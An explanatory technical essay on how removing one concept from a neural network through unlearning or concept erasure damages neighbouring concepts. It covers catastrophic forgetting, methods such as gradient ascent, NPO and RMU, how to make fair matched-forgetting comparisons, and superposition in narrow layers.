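# Damage to neighbouring concepts when a neural network is trained to remove one, and the effect of model size

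## What it means to remove one concept, and what can be lost with it

Concept removal is an attempt to make a trained neural network lose one concept and keep the rest, either by training it further or by editing its weights directly. The concept can be a person, a painter's style, a set of private facts or a field of biology. Researchers call this unlearning in language models and concept erasure in image generators. Developers may want to remove a concept because of privacy law, copyright or safety. Retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted material is an exact method, but it costs far too much for a large model, so nearly everyone adjusts the finished model instead.

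When the concept "cat" is removed from an image generator, the prompt "a cat" should ideally stop producing cats while "a lion" still produces lions. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, then measure the effect on three other relatives of the cat: lynx, tiger and panther. They ran five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model, and used CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures to words, to check whether each picture showed what the prompt named. Before erasure, CLIP recognised the cat and the tiger every time, the lynx in 94% of pictures and the panther in 84%. A method named Receler reduced the cat to 5%, as intended, but it also reduced the tiger to 27%, the panther to 15% and the lynx to 12%. Houses and hot-air balloons stayed at 100% under all five methods.

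Removing a concept can therefore harm its neighbours. It can also lower general quality, though not necessarily in proportion to how well the target is removed or how much its neighbours are harmed. With another of the five methods, AdvUnlearn, CLIP still recognised 99% of the tigers, but pictures of concepts related to the cat dropped from 87.7 to 74.6 on a scale where a higher score means fewer visible flaws. For language models, general quality is usually measured by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two language models some invented facts and then tried to remove a portion of them. One removal method raised the perplexity of the older and smaller model, GPT-2 Small, by more than a fifth, while the model still answered 99% of the questions it was supposed to lose. Collateral damage means any loss on things that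 should have stayed, whether neighbouring concepts or general quality.

### One set of weights for everything

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by a grid of other numbers called weights, and passes on a new list. Training makes many small changes to the weights, each of which makes the output slightly less wrong on the current examples. The weights and a few other adjustable constants are the network's parameters. A layer's width is the number of units in it, which is also the length of the list it passes on. Capacity is a looser term for how much the network can store and keep distinct, which depends on its parameters, width and training.

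A neural network represents a cat as a pattern of activity across many units, with no particular weight reserved for cats. The pattern for a lynx uses many of the same units, because the two animals share fur, ears, a way of sitting and much of the language people use about them. The weights that turn the cat pattern into a picture therefore also produce much of the picture of a lynx. This sharing is mostly useful, because it lets a network trained on a million pictures of cats and a few hundred of lynxes draw a passable lynx. But it also means that changing how the network handles cats risks changing how it handles lynxes. Researchers call the degree of sharing entanglement, and it gets worse when a layer has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions (superposition).

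Researchers noticed the trouble with shared weights in the late 1980s, when networks that were learning something new lost what they had learned before. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen that made the problem famous. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it got all of them right, and then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually. Roger Ratcliff found the same collapse in other networks of the period, and the phenomenon became known as catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

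French treats it as an extreme form of an older puzzle, the stability–plasticity problem, which is how a system can learn new material without wrecking what it has already learned. A network that has learned the ones has weights that suit the ones. Training on the twos changes the weights to suit the twos, and nothing in that training depends on the ones. Even a small change in the weights is often enough to ruin performance on the ones. French attributes the forgetting mainly to overlap between internal representations, and most early remedies reduced that overlap in some way. Reducing it could make the network generalise less well, since the same overlap lets it apply what it has learned to new cases.

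In two early studies, McCloskey and Cohen tried networks with different numbers of internal units and Ratcliff added units, but neither change prevented catastrophic forgetting. Prior training worked much better. *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French's summary of an early-1990s workshop, describes how Phil Hetherington first trained a network on a large body of items similar to the ones it would learn later. The network then encoded the new items with less overlap, and forgetting virtually disappeared. These were tiny networks on toy problems, so I would hesitate to apply the results to a modern model.

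 They do show that a bigger network and a better-prepared network are different things.

### Three meanings of "small"

Studies of model size often use the word "small" for several properties without distinguishing them. A small model can have few parameters, or it can have narrow layers, which leave it fewer dimensions in which to keep concepts apart. The word can also describe a model of any size that has had little pretraining, the long first phase of training on broad data, and so has never formed well-separated concepts.

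Networks with the same number of parameters can have different widths. A simple layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has about a million weights, and twelve such layers have about 12.6 million. Forty-eight layers of width 512 have exactly the same number. If crowding within a layer causes the damage, the narrower network should be damaged more, but a chart of damage against parameter count would put both networks at the same position on the horizontal axis.

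Pretraining is harder to hold fixed when comparing models of different sizes. The two models in Kaleem's experiments have 124 million and 596 million parameters, but the larger one also has 28 blocks of layers instead of 12, is six years newer and was trained on far more text. Any of these could explain a difference between them. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) studied what image classifiers lose when they learn a second task, and varied the parameter count, the length of pretraining and the amount of pretraining data in separate experiments. They also trained one family of networks without pretraining, and extra size brought those networks no clear benefit. When larger models forget less, the reason may therefore be that they make better use of pretraining.

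### How removal differs from learning something new

*A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) divides forgetting into harmful and beneficial kinds. Concept removal involves both in a single training run, which is one reason results on catastrophic forgetting don't automatically apply to it.

McCloskey and Cohen's network lost the ones as a by-product of learning the twos, and was never trained to give wrong answers to 1 + 4. Removal training causes the loss deliberately. Gradient ascent, for example, raises the model's error on examples of the target concept. It therefore directly changes the weights that produce cats, many of which also produce lynxes. McCloskey and Cohen's network also learned the ones and the twos in separate rounds, whereas a pretrained model learned cats and lynxes together, from the same data, under conditions that favoured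 using the same weights for both.

Removal can also overshoot, since it has no natural stopping point, whereas training on a new task can stop once the network has learned it. Kaleem compared models that had lost a fact, the birth city of an invented person, with a model that had never learned it. In the GPT-2 experiments, the never-taught model typically gave the correct city a probability of about one in 8,000. After removal with a common method, negative preference optimisation, the probability was below one in 100 trillion. Simply never learning about a person would not make a model rank that person's true birthplace so far below other cities. Part of the drop was general damage, since the same models also gave much lower probabilities to answers about people who were not in any model's training data.

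### What to compare with what

Every removal method needs examples. The forget set represents the concept to be removed, and the retain set holds examples on which the model's behaviour should not change. In Kaleem's design, the forget set covers 48 invented people and the retain set covers another 60. The choice of examples is less clear-cut for a concept like "cat", because a method can only work from the pictures or sentences it is given, and no list of these captures the whole concept.

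A neighbouring concept is one that should stay but is close to the target in some way. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that erasing a fine-grained category can weaken categories that are similar in meaning or appearance. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) notes that erasure guided by example images can suppress concepts unrelated in meaning because they share a shape or pose with the target. Amara and colleagues include pairs such as lock and key, which look nothing alike but often appear together. Two concepts may also be close inside a network for reasons no person would guess. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that concepts more similar to the erased one take more damage, so the damage a study measures depends largely on which neighbours it tests, and a study that tests only distant concepts can miss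 it.

Some loss near the target may be unavoidable. If cats taught the model part of what it knows about lynxes, then a model that never saw a cat would draw lynxes somewhat worse. The retrained reference, a model trained from the start without the forget set, shows how much worse. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, define collateral forgetting against this reference, as damage to examples that retraining would have preserved. For any score on a neighbouring concept,

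before − after = (before − retrained) + (retrained − after).

Suppose a model scores 94 on the lynx before removal and 70 after, while the retrained reference scores 90. Of the 24 points lost, 4 were unavoidable, so only the other 20 count against the method. The unavoidable loss may differ between small and large models.

Training the reference for a large pretrained model takes more compute than almost anyone has, so most studies use the original model as their baseline, which doesn't separate the two parts. Kaleem avoided this problem by adding the facts in a short extra round of training. Repeating that round without the forget set, on 540 of the 972 training records, takes little compute.

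The same experiments show that two models can give equally few correct answers about the target but differ a good deal in how much of it they still store. Kaleem froze the lower layers of some models so that removal changed only the upper ones and the facts certainly survived. Judged by their answers, these models were almost impossible to tell from the never-taught model. This is called suppression, meaning that the target no longer appears in the answers but is still stored in the weights. One way to expose suppression is to measure how quickly a model relearns the target. French notes that researchers were already retraining "forgetful" networks around 1989 and finding that many recovered the lost material very quickly. In Kaleem's tests, models that had passed one internal check for the facts still relearned them much faster than a model that had never known them.

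### Matched forgetting

If training stops early, the neighbouring concepts survive but so does the target, and if it continues, both are lost. The trade-off curve for a given model and method shows the best retained performance achievable at each degree of forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues plot a curve of this type, which they call the forgetting frontier, for models learning a new task, by testing each model at many training steps and learning rates. A single point on such a curve is weak evidence about the model, because a different number of steps would have given a different point.

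The invented figures below show how this goes wrong. Two models answer five-option questions, so random guessing would score about 20%. Both models are then trained to remove a concept, using the same settings.

| Model and stage | Target score | Neighbour score | Points lost on neighbour | Share of starting score lost | Share lost, counting only score above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, before removal | 80 | 60 | | | |
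| Small, after 100 steps | 25 | 45 | 15 | 25% | 38% |
| Large, before removal | 90 | 80 | | | |
| Large, after 100 steps | 60 | 74 | 6 | 8% | 10% |
| Large, after 300 steps | 25 | 60 | 20 | 25% | 33% |

Matched forgetting is the rule that two models should be compared only at points where they have lost the target to the same degree. After 100 steps, the large model has lost 6 points on the neighbour and the small model has lost 15. But the large model still answers 60% of the questions about the target. It has lost less of both concepts, so its smaller loss on the neighbour doesn't show that it is more selective. After 300 steps, the large model scores 25 on the target, the same as the small model, and has lost 20 points on the neighbour, more than the small model.

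Even then, which model in the table did worse depends on how the damage is measured. The large model lost more points, but both models lost the same share of their starting scores, and after correcting for chance the large model lost a slightly smaller share. The large model also ended with the higher neighbour score, 60 against 45, though it started with the higher score too. Each of these readings is valid, but a study that reports only one of them, without the starting scores, could make the large model look worse, equal or better.

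Both problems appear in real measurements. In the cat experiment by Amara and colleagues, the method UCE looks much gentler than Receler because it left the tiger at 90%, but it also left the cat itself at 47%. MACE is a fairer comparison for Receler. It brought the cat down to 7%, close to Receler's 5%, and kept the tiger at 86%, so the difference between these two methods in damage to the tiger reflects selectivity. Starting scores also affect the comparison. When the same researchers erased "goat" with the method ESD, recognition of sheep fell by 30 points and recognition of ibex by only 15. But Stable Diffusion had produced a recognisable ibex only 46% of the time before the erasure, against 99% for sheep, so each lost roughly a third of its starting score.

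Researchers have several ways to make models comparable. Kaleem compares models only at the first checkpoint where each answers at most 15% of the forget questions, keeps at least 80% of its retain accuracy and has perplexity no more than 20% above its starting value. Several combinations of model and method never met these criteria. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, blend the weights from before and after removal until retention is equal across methods, then compare how much each method has removed. Ramasesh and colleagues dealt with unequal starting points by cutting short the first-task training of their pretrained networks, so that these began no better than the networks without pretraining.

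A fair comparison between two models also requires the same forget set and the same neighbouring concepts for both. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) increased the similarity between forget and retain images step by step, and every removal method it tested got worse as the images became more alike. At the highest similarity tested, no method could raise the error on one set without raising it on the other.

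The question is therefore whether a larger network loses less of the neighbouring concepts than a smaller one when the target concept has been removed equally from both. This is narrower than whether large models forget less.

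## Why removal training damages the nearest concepts most

Whether a larger network should lose less of its neighbouring concepts depends on why removal training damages them. Part of the reason lies in the loss functions that removal methods minimise, and much of the rest can be derived with some algebra on simple models.

### Four removal methods

A network learns by reducing a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer after the prompt. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Each step of ordinary training moves the weights a small distance against the gradient.

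Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, compared four removal methods that recur throughout research on language models. They differ mainly in what they put in place of the ordinary loss. Gradient ascent just reverses its sign on the forget set:

L(GA) = average over the forget set of log p

Reducing this number makes the correct answers less probable. Each step changes every weight in the direction that most quickly makes the model worse at the forget examples, and the formula includes no other examples.

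Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, with a number λ that sets how much this second term counts:

L(GD) = L(GA) + λ · average over the retain set of −log p

Each step now pushes the forget answers down and pulls the retain answers up.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They adapted it from a method that trains models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and kept only the rejected answer. NPO compares p with p₀, the probability that the original model gave to the same answer:

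L(NPO) = (2/β) · average over the forget set of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

A step of NPO also makes the forget answers less probable, but it pushes less hard on answers that are already much less probable than they were before unlearning. The positive number β controls how soon the push weakens.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) ignores the answers and works on h, the list of numbers that one chosen layer passes on. It draws a random direction u and a scale c at the start and keeps both fixed:

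L(RMU) = average over the forget set of ‖h − c·u‖² + λ · average over the retain set of ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h₀ is the output of the original model's layer for the same text. Each training step moves the internal representation of forget text towards an arbitrary point and keeps the representation of retain text where it was. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced this method for removing knowledge useful for biological weapons and cyberattacks. The method computes the loss at a single layer and changes the weights of only three layers.

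An early version of the method, which steered towards a "novice" direction instead of a random one, cut a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biological-weapons questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's average on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within MMLU, RMU preserved scores in college biology and college computer science but greatly lowered those in virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the knowledge it was removing.

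The retain set in those experiments was general text from Wikipedia, which gives the method little information about which parts of virology are harmless. The researchers had also collected a retain set of harmless biology text, but found that the early version of the method worked better with unrelated text, because training on related text taught the model some of what it was supposed to lose. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) instead attributes the damage to the random direction, because it has no connection to the meaning of the forget text. It proposes moving the representation mainly along the dimensions that matter most for the forget set.

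### Why gradient ascent never finishes

Consider a classifier with one layer, which scores each possible answer by multiplying the features of the input, x, by a set of weights. The gradient of log p with respect to the correct answer's weights is

(1 − p) · x

In ordinary training, the factor 1 − p slows learning as p, the probability the model gives the correct answer, approaches 1. At p = 0.99, the factor is only 0.01. Gradient ascent has the same factor but lowers p, so the factor grows during removal. It reaches 0.999 at p = 0.001, which makes the method's steps largest when almost nothing is left to remove. Gradient ascent also has no minimum to reach, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero.

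Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves a simple classifier's weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. They then tested the method with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. When removing two authors, the model came closest to one retrained without them at the sixth step, then rapidly got worse. With larger forget sets, its general usefulness soon dropped to zero and it produced gibberish.

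NPO follows the same gradient, multiplied by a weight:

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start p equals p₀, so W is 1 and the step is identical to gradient ascent. With β = 1, W drops to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. The distance between the network's weights and their starting point then grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. When the task on TOFU was to remove 20 authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method tested that brought the model's answers about them statistically close to those of a retrained model while keeping most of the original model's usefulness. Raising the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain term preserved the form of an answer while NPO removed the facts.

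The fading is only partial. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely still has a W of 0.77, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Language models are also commonly trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients by their recent size. If the gradient fades on every forget example at once, the steps may not shrink in proportion. This may help explain why the NPO models in Kaleem's experiments overshot so far.

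Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) also point out in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* that gradient ascent and NPO specify which answer should become less likely, but not which answers should replace it. A model can make the original answer less likely by favouring a few alternatives, by spreading probability widely, or by getting worse at predicting text in general. Borisiuk and colleagues report that Llama 3.1, after removal training, named the capital of France as "LaBaguette". Di Gennaro and colleagues' method stops once the original next word no longer dominates the most likely alternatives at enough positions in the forget text. This prevents overshooting, but removal can also harm neighbouring concepts in other ways.

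### What one step does to another example

Suppose that g_f is the gradient of the loss on a forget example and g_q is the gradient on a neighbour. Gradient ascent changes the weights by η·g_f, where η is a small step size. For a small enough step, the loss on any example changes by the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the weights (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). Therefore

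change in forget loss ≈ η · ⟨g_f, g_f⟩

change in neighbour loss ≈ η · ⟨g_q, g_f⟩

Dividing one by the other gives the damage for each unit of forgetting:

⟨g_q, g_f⟩ / ⟨g_f, g_f⟩

Suppose a network has three weights, and g_f, the gradient of the loss on the forgotten concept, is (2, 1, 0). A neighbour with gradient (1, 1, 1) has an inner product of 3 with g_f, and ⟨g_f, g_f⟩ is 5, so the neighbour's loss rises by 0.6 for each unit increase in the forgotten concept's loss. The loss on an unrelated example with gradient (0, 0, 3) doesn't change, and the loss on an example with gradient (−1, 0, 2) falls by 0.4.

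The ratio doesn't depend on the step size, so training more slowly does the same damage for the same amount of forgetting, as long as the steps are small and the gradients haven't changed much. With a single forget example, NPO's weight W also cancels, because it shortens the step without changing its direction. To first order, NPO is therefore no more selective than gradient ascent on one example. It can be more selective on a whole forget set because it stops training on examples the model has already forgotten while continuing on the others.

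Gradient difference does turn the step. If g_r is the gradient on the retain set, the neighbour's loss changes by about

η · (⟨g_q, g_f⟩ − λ · ⟨g_q, g_r⟩)

The retain term therefore protects a neighbouring concept only to the extent that the retain examples push the weights in a direction that helps that concept. Under this approximation, general encyclopaedia text would do a lot to protect the model's fluency in English but much less to protect its knowledge of virology.

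In the one-layer classifier, each gradient is the model's error on an example multiplied by that example's features. The inner product of two gradients therefore includes the overlap between the examples' features as a factor. Cats and lynxes have similar features, which increases the effect of a training step on the cat on the model's output for the lynx. But a well-trained network makes only small errors on the lynx, so g_q is small and the first-order formula predicts hardly any damage. Following the whole run of training helps explain why the damage still occurs.

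### Damage grows with the square of the overlap

Dolgova and Stich work this out exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of an example's features. The data follow a true linear rule plus random noise of variance σ². The model starts from the best fit to all the data, and gradient ascent then removes one example with features x_f by raising its squared error.

Each step multiplies the model's error on that example by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖². It also adds 2η⟨x_q, x_f⟩ times the forget error to the error on a neighbour with features x_q. If the errors before removal were e_f and e_q, the neighbour's error after T steps is

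e_q + a · e_f, where a = ⟨x_q, x_f⟩ · [(1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1] / ‖x_f‖²

Squaring this gives e_q² + 2a·e_q·e_f + a²·e_f². The middle term is the first-order effect. When the training set is large, this term nearly vanishes on averaging over the noise, because the errors on the two examples are almost unrelated and the push is about as likely to reduce the neighbour's error as to increase it. The last term is never negative, so averaging does not cancel it. Comparing with a retrained model rather than the original adds an even smaller correction. The excess loss on the neighbour is therefore about a²σ², which grows with the square of the overlap ⟨x_q, x_f⟩.

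To put numbers on it, let all feature lists have length 1, with η = 0.05 and σ² = 0.1. A retained example then has a typical squared error of about 0.1 before removal. The excess is:

| Overlap with the removed example | Excess squared error after 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.206 | 2.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The damage is in the ratio 9 to 1 to 0, since 0.81 is nine times 0.09. After ten steps, the near neighbour's error roughly tripled, while the more distant one's rose by less than a quarter. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the damage by about thirteen without changing the ratio, so stopping early limits the harm to neighbours but doesn't spread it more evenly. An overlap of −0.9 would cause as much damage as one of 0.9, because squaring removes the sign.

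Dolgova and Stich checked the formula on artificial data with 5,000 points in ten dimensions, and the excess error rose with the overlap, as expected. Linear regression is much simpler than a language model, but the result shows that damage can concentrate on the neighbours even without the complications of deep networks.

### Random labels and retain-set training

Other methods train the model to give wrong answers on the forget examples instead of penalising right ones. Dolgova and Stich analyse a version that draws a new random label for every forget example at every step, using a two-way classifier. The classifier gives each example a score, where 0 means a 50% probability and 4 means about 98%. They assume the classifier has at least as many dimensions as examples and fits its training data exactly, so retraining wouldn't change the scores of retained examples.

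Without weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights a little at each step, their result for one removed example is

change in neighbour's score = (⟨x_q, x_f⟩ / ⟨x_f, x_f⟩) · change in forget example's score

Suppose random labels lower the forget example's score from 4 to 0. A neighbour that also started at 4 and has an overlap of 0.9 drops to 0.4, a probability of about 60%. One with an overlap of 0.3 drops only to 2.8, or about 94%. These figures hold for any number of steps and any learning rate that produce the same drop on the forget example, so in this model the neighbour's drop at matched forgetting depends only on its overlap. When several examples are removed, the drop depends instead on the part of x_q that lies in the space their features span.

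With weight decay, training on random labels alone for long enough would bring every score to zero, and the classifier would then give both labels equal odds on every input.

Training on the whole retain set at the same time greatly reduces this damage, but only for the examples in that set. As weight decay becomes negligible and training converges, the scores of all retained training examples return to what retraining would have given. Scores for new examples can still be wrong, because any part of their features that lies along the removed examples stays tied to the random labels. Measurements on the retain set would therefore show no damage, while scores for unseen pictures of a lynx could still be worse. The theory thus gives a reason to test neighbouring concepts on examples not used in the removal.

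The image experiments in the same paper show the damage concentrating in this way. When Dolgova and Stich removed the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits, the digits with representations closest to the 9 lost the most accuracy relative to retraining, under both gradient ascent and random labels. In a harder test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they removed only half of the training pictures of couches. The figures below are accuracies in per cent for a 56-layer network. Influence unlearning estimates how much each example contributed to the weights, and local teacher distillation is Dolgova and Stich's own method.

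| Model | Removed couches | Kept couches | New couches | All kept pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 99.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 98.6 |
| Random labels | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 94.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 99.6 |
| Local teacher distillation | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 99.4 |

Gradient ascent and influence unlearning did almost no harm according to the last column, though both severely damaged recognition of the kept couches. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on those couches by 33 points compared with retraining. This left them slightly less recognisable than the couches it was supposed to remove, so it barely distinguished between the two groups. With 90% of the couches removed, the model recognised 17.6% of the kept ones after influence unlearning, against 98.8% after retraining, while its accuracy on all kept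 pictures was still 97.8%. The table is poor evidence for ranking the methods, because they did not all reach the same degree of forgetting, but it is much better evidence that an average can hide severe damage to similar pictures.

In this experiment, random labels lowered the score on the kept couches by about 11 points but did no harm to new couches, so the results don't match the theory perfectly.

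Dolgova and Stich also used a single step of gradient ascent as a diagnostic. Even that one step lowered accuracy most on the kept pictures most similar to the removed ones, as expected from the gradient argument.

Their own method avoids random labels because a retrained network would still recognise many of the removed couches, having seen others. They instead trained a small network on the 1,000 kept pictures most similar to the removed ones, and used its predictions for the removed pictures as the new labels. When they trained the small network on randomly chosen kept pictures, the final model recognised only 20% of the removed couches, compared with 47% for the retrained reference. The small network therefore has to be trained on similar pictures, so protecting the neighbours requires knowing which examples they are.

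### Coherence and stability

*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026) studies whether removal training can move a trained network away from a low point of its loss. It treats the loss near that point as a bowl. Each example has a curvature matrix, which describes how steeply that example's loss rises as the weights move in each direction. Each removal step changes the weights to lower the loss on the retain examples and raise it on the forget examples. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the forget examples' share of the step.

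A single direction in weight space shows how this works on average. If r is the curvature of the retain loss in that direction and f the curvature of the forget loss, each step multiplies the network's distance from the bottom by

1 − η(1 − α)r + ηαf

With α = 0.3 and equal curvatures, the retain part outweighs the forget part, and the network returns to where it was. If r is zero, the network moves away along that direction, and the forget loss rises while the retain loss stays the same. If r is 1 and f is 3, the network also moves away, but the retain loss rises a third as fast as the forget loss. Removing a concept harmlessly therefore requires directions that affect the forget loss but barely affect the retain loss.

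Coherence measures how much the examples' curvatures point in the same directions. Chang and Khanna pair every retain example with every forget example and blend each pair's two curvature matrices into one. They measure the overlap between every two blends and collect the results in a new matrix. The coherence σ (unrelated to the noise above) is the largest eigenvalue of this new matrix divided by the largest curvature of any single blend. An eigenvalue here measures how strongly a matrix stretches a list of numbers along one direction.

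The main theorem also takes account of the randomness that comes from training on small batches of examples, which can throw a network out of the bowl even when the average step pulls it back. The network is certain to leave when

λ ≥ √2·σ / (η · [(1 − α)·n_f·√(n_r/B − 1) + α·n_r·√(n_f/B − 1)])

where λ is the largest curvature of the average blend, n_r and n_f are the sizes of the two sets and B is the batch size. Higher coherence raises the threshold, because the upward and downward steps then largely cancel. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch lowers it. In simulations built to fit the assumptions, the predicted boundary closely followed the real one.

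In this theory, leaving the bowl counts as successful removal, so the theorems give conditions under which a network resists removal but don't measure the effect on the retain examples. Chang and Khanna give a verbal argument for the connection to damage. When coherence between the retain and forget data is high, any update strong enough to remove the target also disturbs what should stay, but when it is low, some update directions affect only the target. The single-direction calculation supports this. The damage to the kept couches also fits, since gradient ascent harmed them badly while forgetting less than retraining would. However, σ mixes coherence between the two sets with coherence within each, so a high value doesn't prove that the two sets are entangled.

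The same paper predicts that memorised details are easier to remove than shared patterns, because a detail peculiar to one example has little in common with the curvature of any other. Chang and Khanna tested this on an 18-layer image classifier by adding increasing amounts of noise to its training pictures, which forced it to memorise more. After 450 steps of removal, the loss on the forget set was 2.5 with the least noise, 2.9 with a medium amount and 5.6 with the most. The spread between runs is too large to tell the first two figures apart, and Chang and Khanna didn't report the loss on retained pictures. If the prediction holds, a phone number should be easier to remove than a concept like "cat", which thousands of examples share.

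Chang and Khanna also suggest that random labels reduce the coupling between forget and retain data by turning the forget gradients into noise. The results of Dolgova and Stich make this doubtful. In their classifier, an example's features determine the direction of its gradient and a random label changes only the gradient's size and sign, so the noise still mainly affects the neighbouring concepts.

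### Why learning a similar task can be safer

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) studied ordinary catastrophic forgetting in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained image classifiers on one task and then another, and found the most forgetting when the two tasks were moderately similar. The points above suggest instead that the closest concepts should suffer most.

They reached this result after two findings seemed to conflict. A network trained to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when it then learned two other objects than when it learned two animals. But when a network first learned two animals and two objects together, later training on other objects reduced its performance on the original objects more than on the animals. In the first case, training had not required the network to represent animals and objects differently, so it represented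 the new animals as moderately similar to the objects it had learned. In the second, the network had already learned to represent the two groups differently, so training on objects interfered less with what it had learned about animals.

A simplified model explains both cases. Ramasesh and colleagues freeze the features after the first task and let only the last layer learn, because they had found that the layers nearest the output change most and cause most of the forgetting. The score of an old example x then changes by

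−η · sum over new examples x′ of (feature overlap of x and x′) · (slope of the loss at x′)

The slope measures how strongly, and in which direction, the new example's loss pushes its score. If the overlaps are zero, the scores on old examples don't change. If the new task is identical to the old one, the overlaps are as large as they can be, but the network already gives the right answers and further training only reinforces them. Forgetting requires both overlap and disagreement between the old and new answers, and moderately similar tasks have some of each.

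Removal training creates the disagreement between concepts, so the disagreement doesn't shrink as the concepts get closer. As a crude calculation, let s be the similarity of two tasks, and suppose that damage is proportional to similarity times disagreement. If the disagreement in ordinary learning is 1 − s, the damage is proportional to s(1 − s), which is 0.09 at a similarity of 0.1, rises to 0.25 at 0.5 and returns to 0.09 at 0.9. In removal the disagreement stays at 1, so the damage at those similarities is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Cats and lynxes share so much that learning about lynxes can strengthen what a network knows about cats, but removing cats damages the knowledge they share.

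This prediction comes from simple models, and a retain term complicates it by pulling the shared features back. But it means that how well a network resists forgetting when it learns something new may not predict how selectively it can lose a concept, because features shared by two concepts can reduce forgetting during learning but spread the damage during removal.

### Where the simple models stop applying

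The gradient formula describes one small step, but removal takes many. In a deep network, each step changes the gradients, so the overlap between two examples can grow or shrink during removal, even if it starts small. One can still add up the effects of all the steps, but the overlap measured before removal no longer determines the total.

Training also changes the network's features, whereas linear regression and the frozen-feature model treat them as fixed. One of Dolgova and Stich's experiments happens to test this assumption. They trained a small classifier on features from the original network, using only kept pictures, and it recognised 98.5% of the removed couches, compared with 47.4% for a network retrained from scratch. The original features already contained what the network had learned from the removed pictures, so retraining only the last layer would have been a very misleading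 reference. RMU is even further from the linear setting because it is designed to change the features.

Chang and Khanna's bowl is most accurate near the starting point, but successful removal moves the network away from that point. Their theory can predict that a network will escape, but not where it will end up or how well it will perform there. They also assume that every training example has a gradient of zero at the start. This suits an image classifier that has fitted its training set perfectly, but not a language model that still predicts much of its training text poorly. For a big model, the curvature matrix of even a single example is too large to compute exactly, so researchers cannot calculate the coherence of cats and lynxes exactly.

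Which concepts are near neighbours depends on the network. Ramasesh and colleagues made a classifier treat new images as less similar to the old ones by adding a third category of assorted other pictures to the first task. This reduced later forgetting, although the two tasks were otherwise unchanged. The overlap between two concepts depends on training and on how many dimensions a layer has to keep them apart, whereas the theories above all take it as given.

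## What limited capacity implies for removing one concept

A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 directions that are all at right angles to one another. A language model has to represent tens of thousands of words, and many more people, places and ideas, so its concepts have to share dimensions. This suggests that if crowding makes concepts overlap, and overlap spreads the damage, removing a concept from a wider network should do less damage to the others. The argument is strong for unrelated concepts but much weaker for close neighbours.

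### More concepts than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this crowding in very small networks. They treat each property of the input as a feature, and each feature as a direction in the layer. Their network compresses n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The list x gives the strength of each feature, column W_i of the grid W is the direction for feature i, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

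Σ I_i · (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ I_j · (W_i · W_j)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i and the second sum covers all pairs of different features. The first part falls as the network represents more features. The second part, interference, rises as their directions overlap. In this linear version, it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions. With the ReLU it can pay, provided each feature is rarely present, because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

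In one experiment, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Suppose someone now deletes one of the five directions, u, by subtracting from every other direction v the part that lies along u. A direction of length 1 then keeps a squared length of

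1 − (u · v)²

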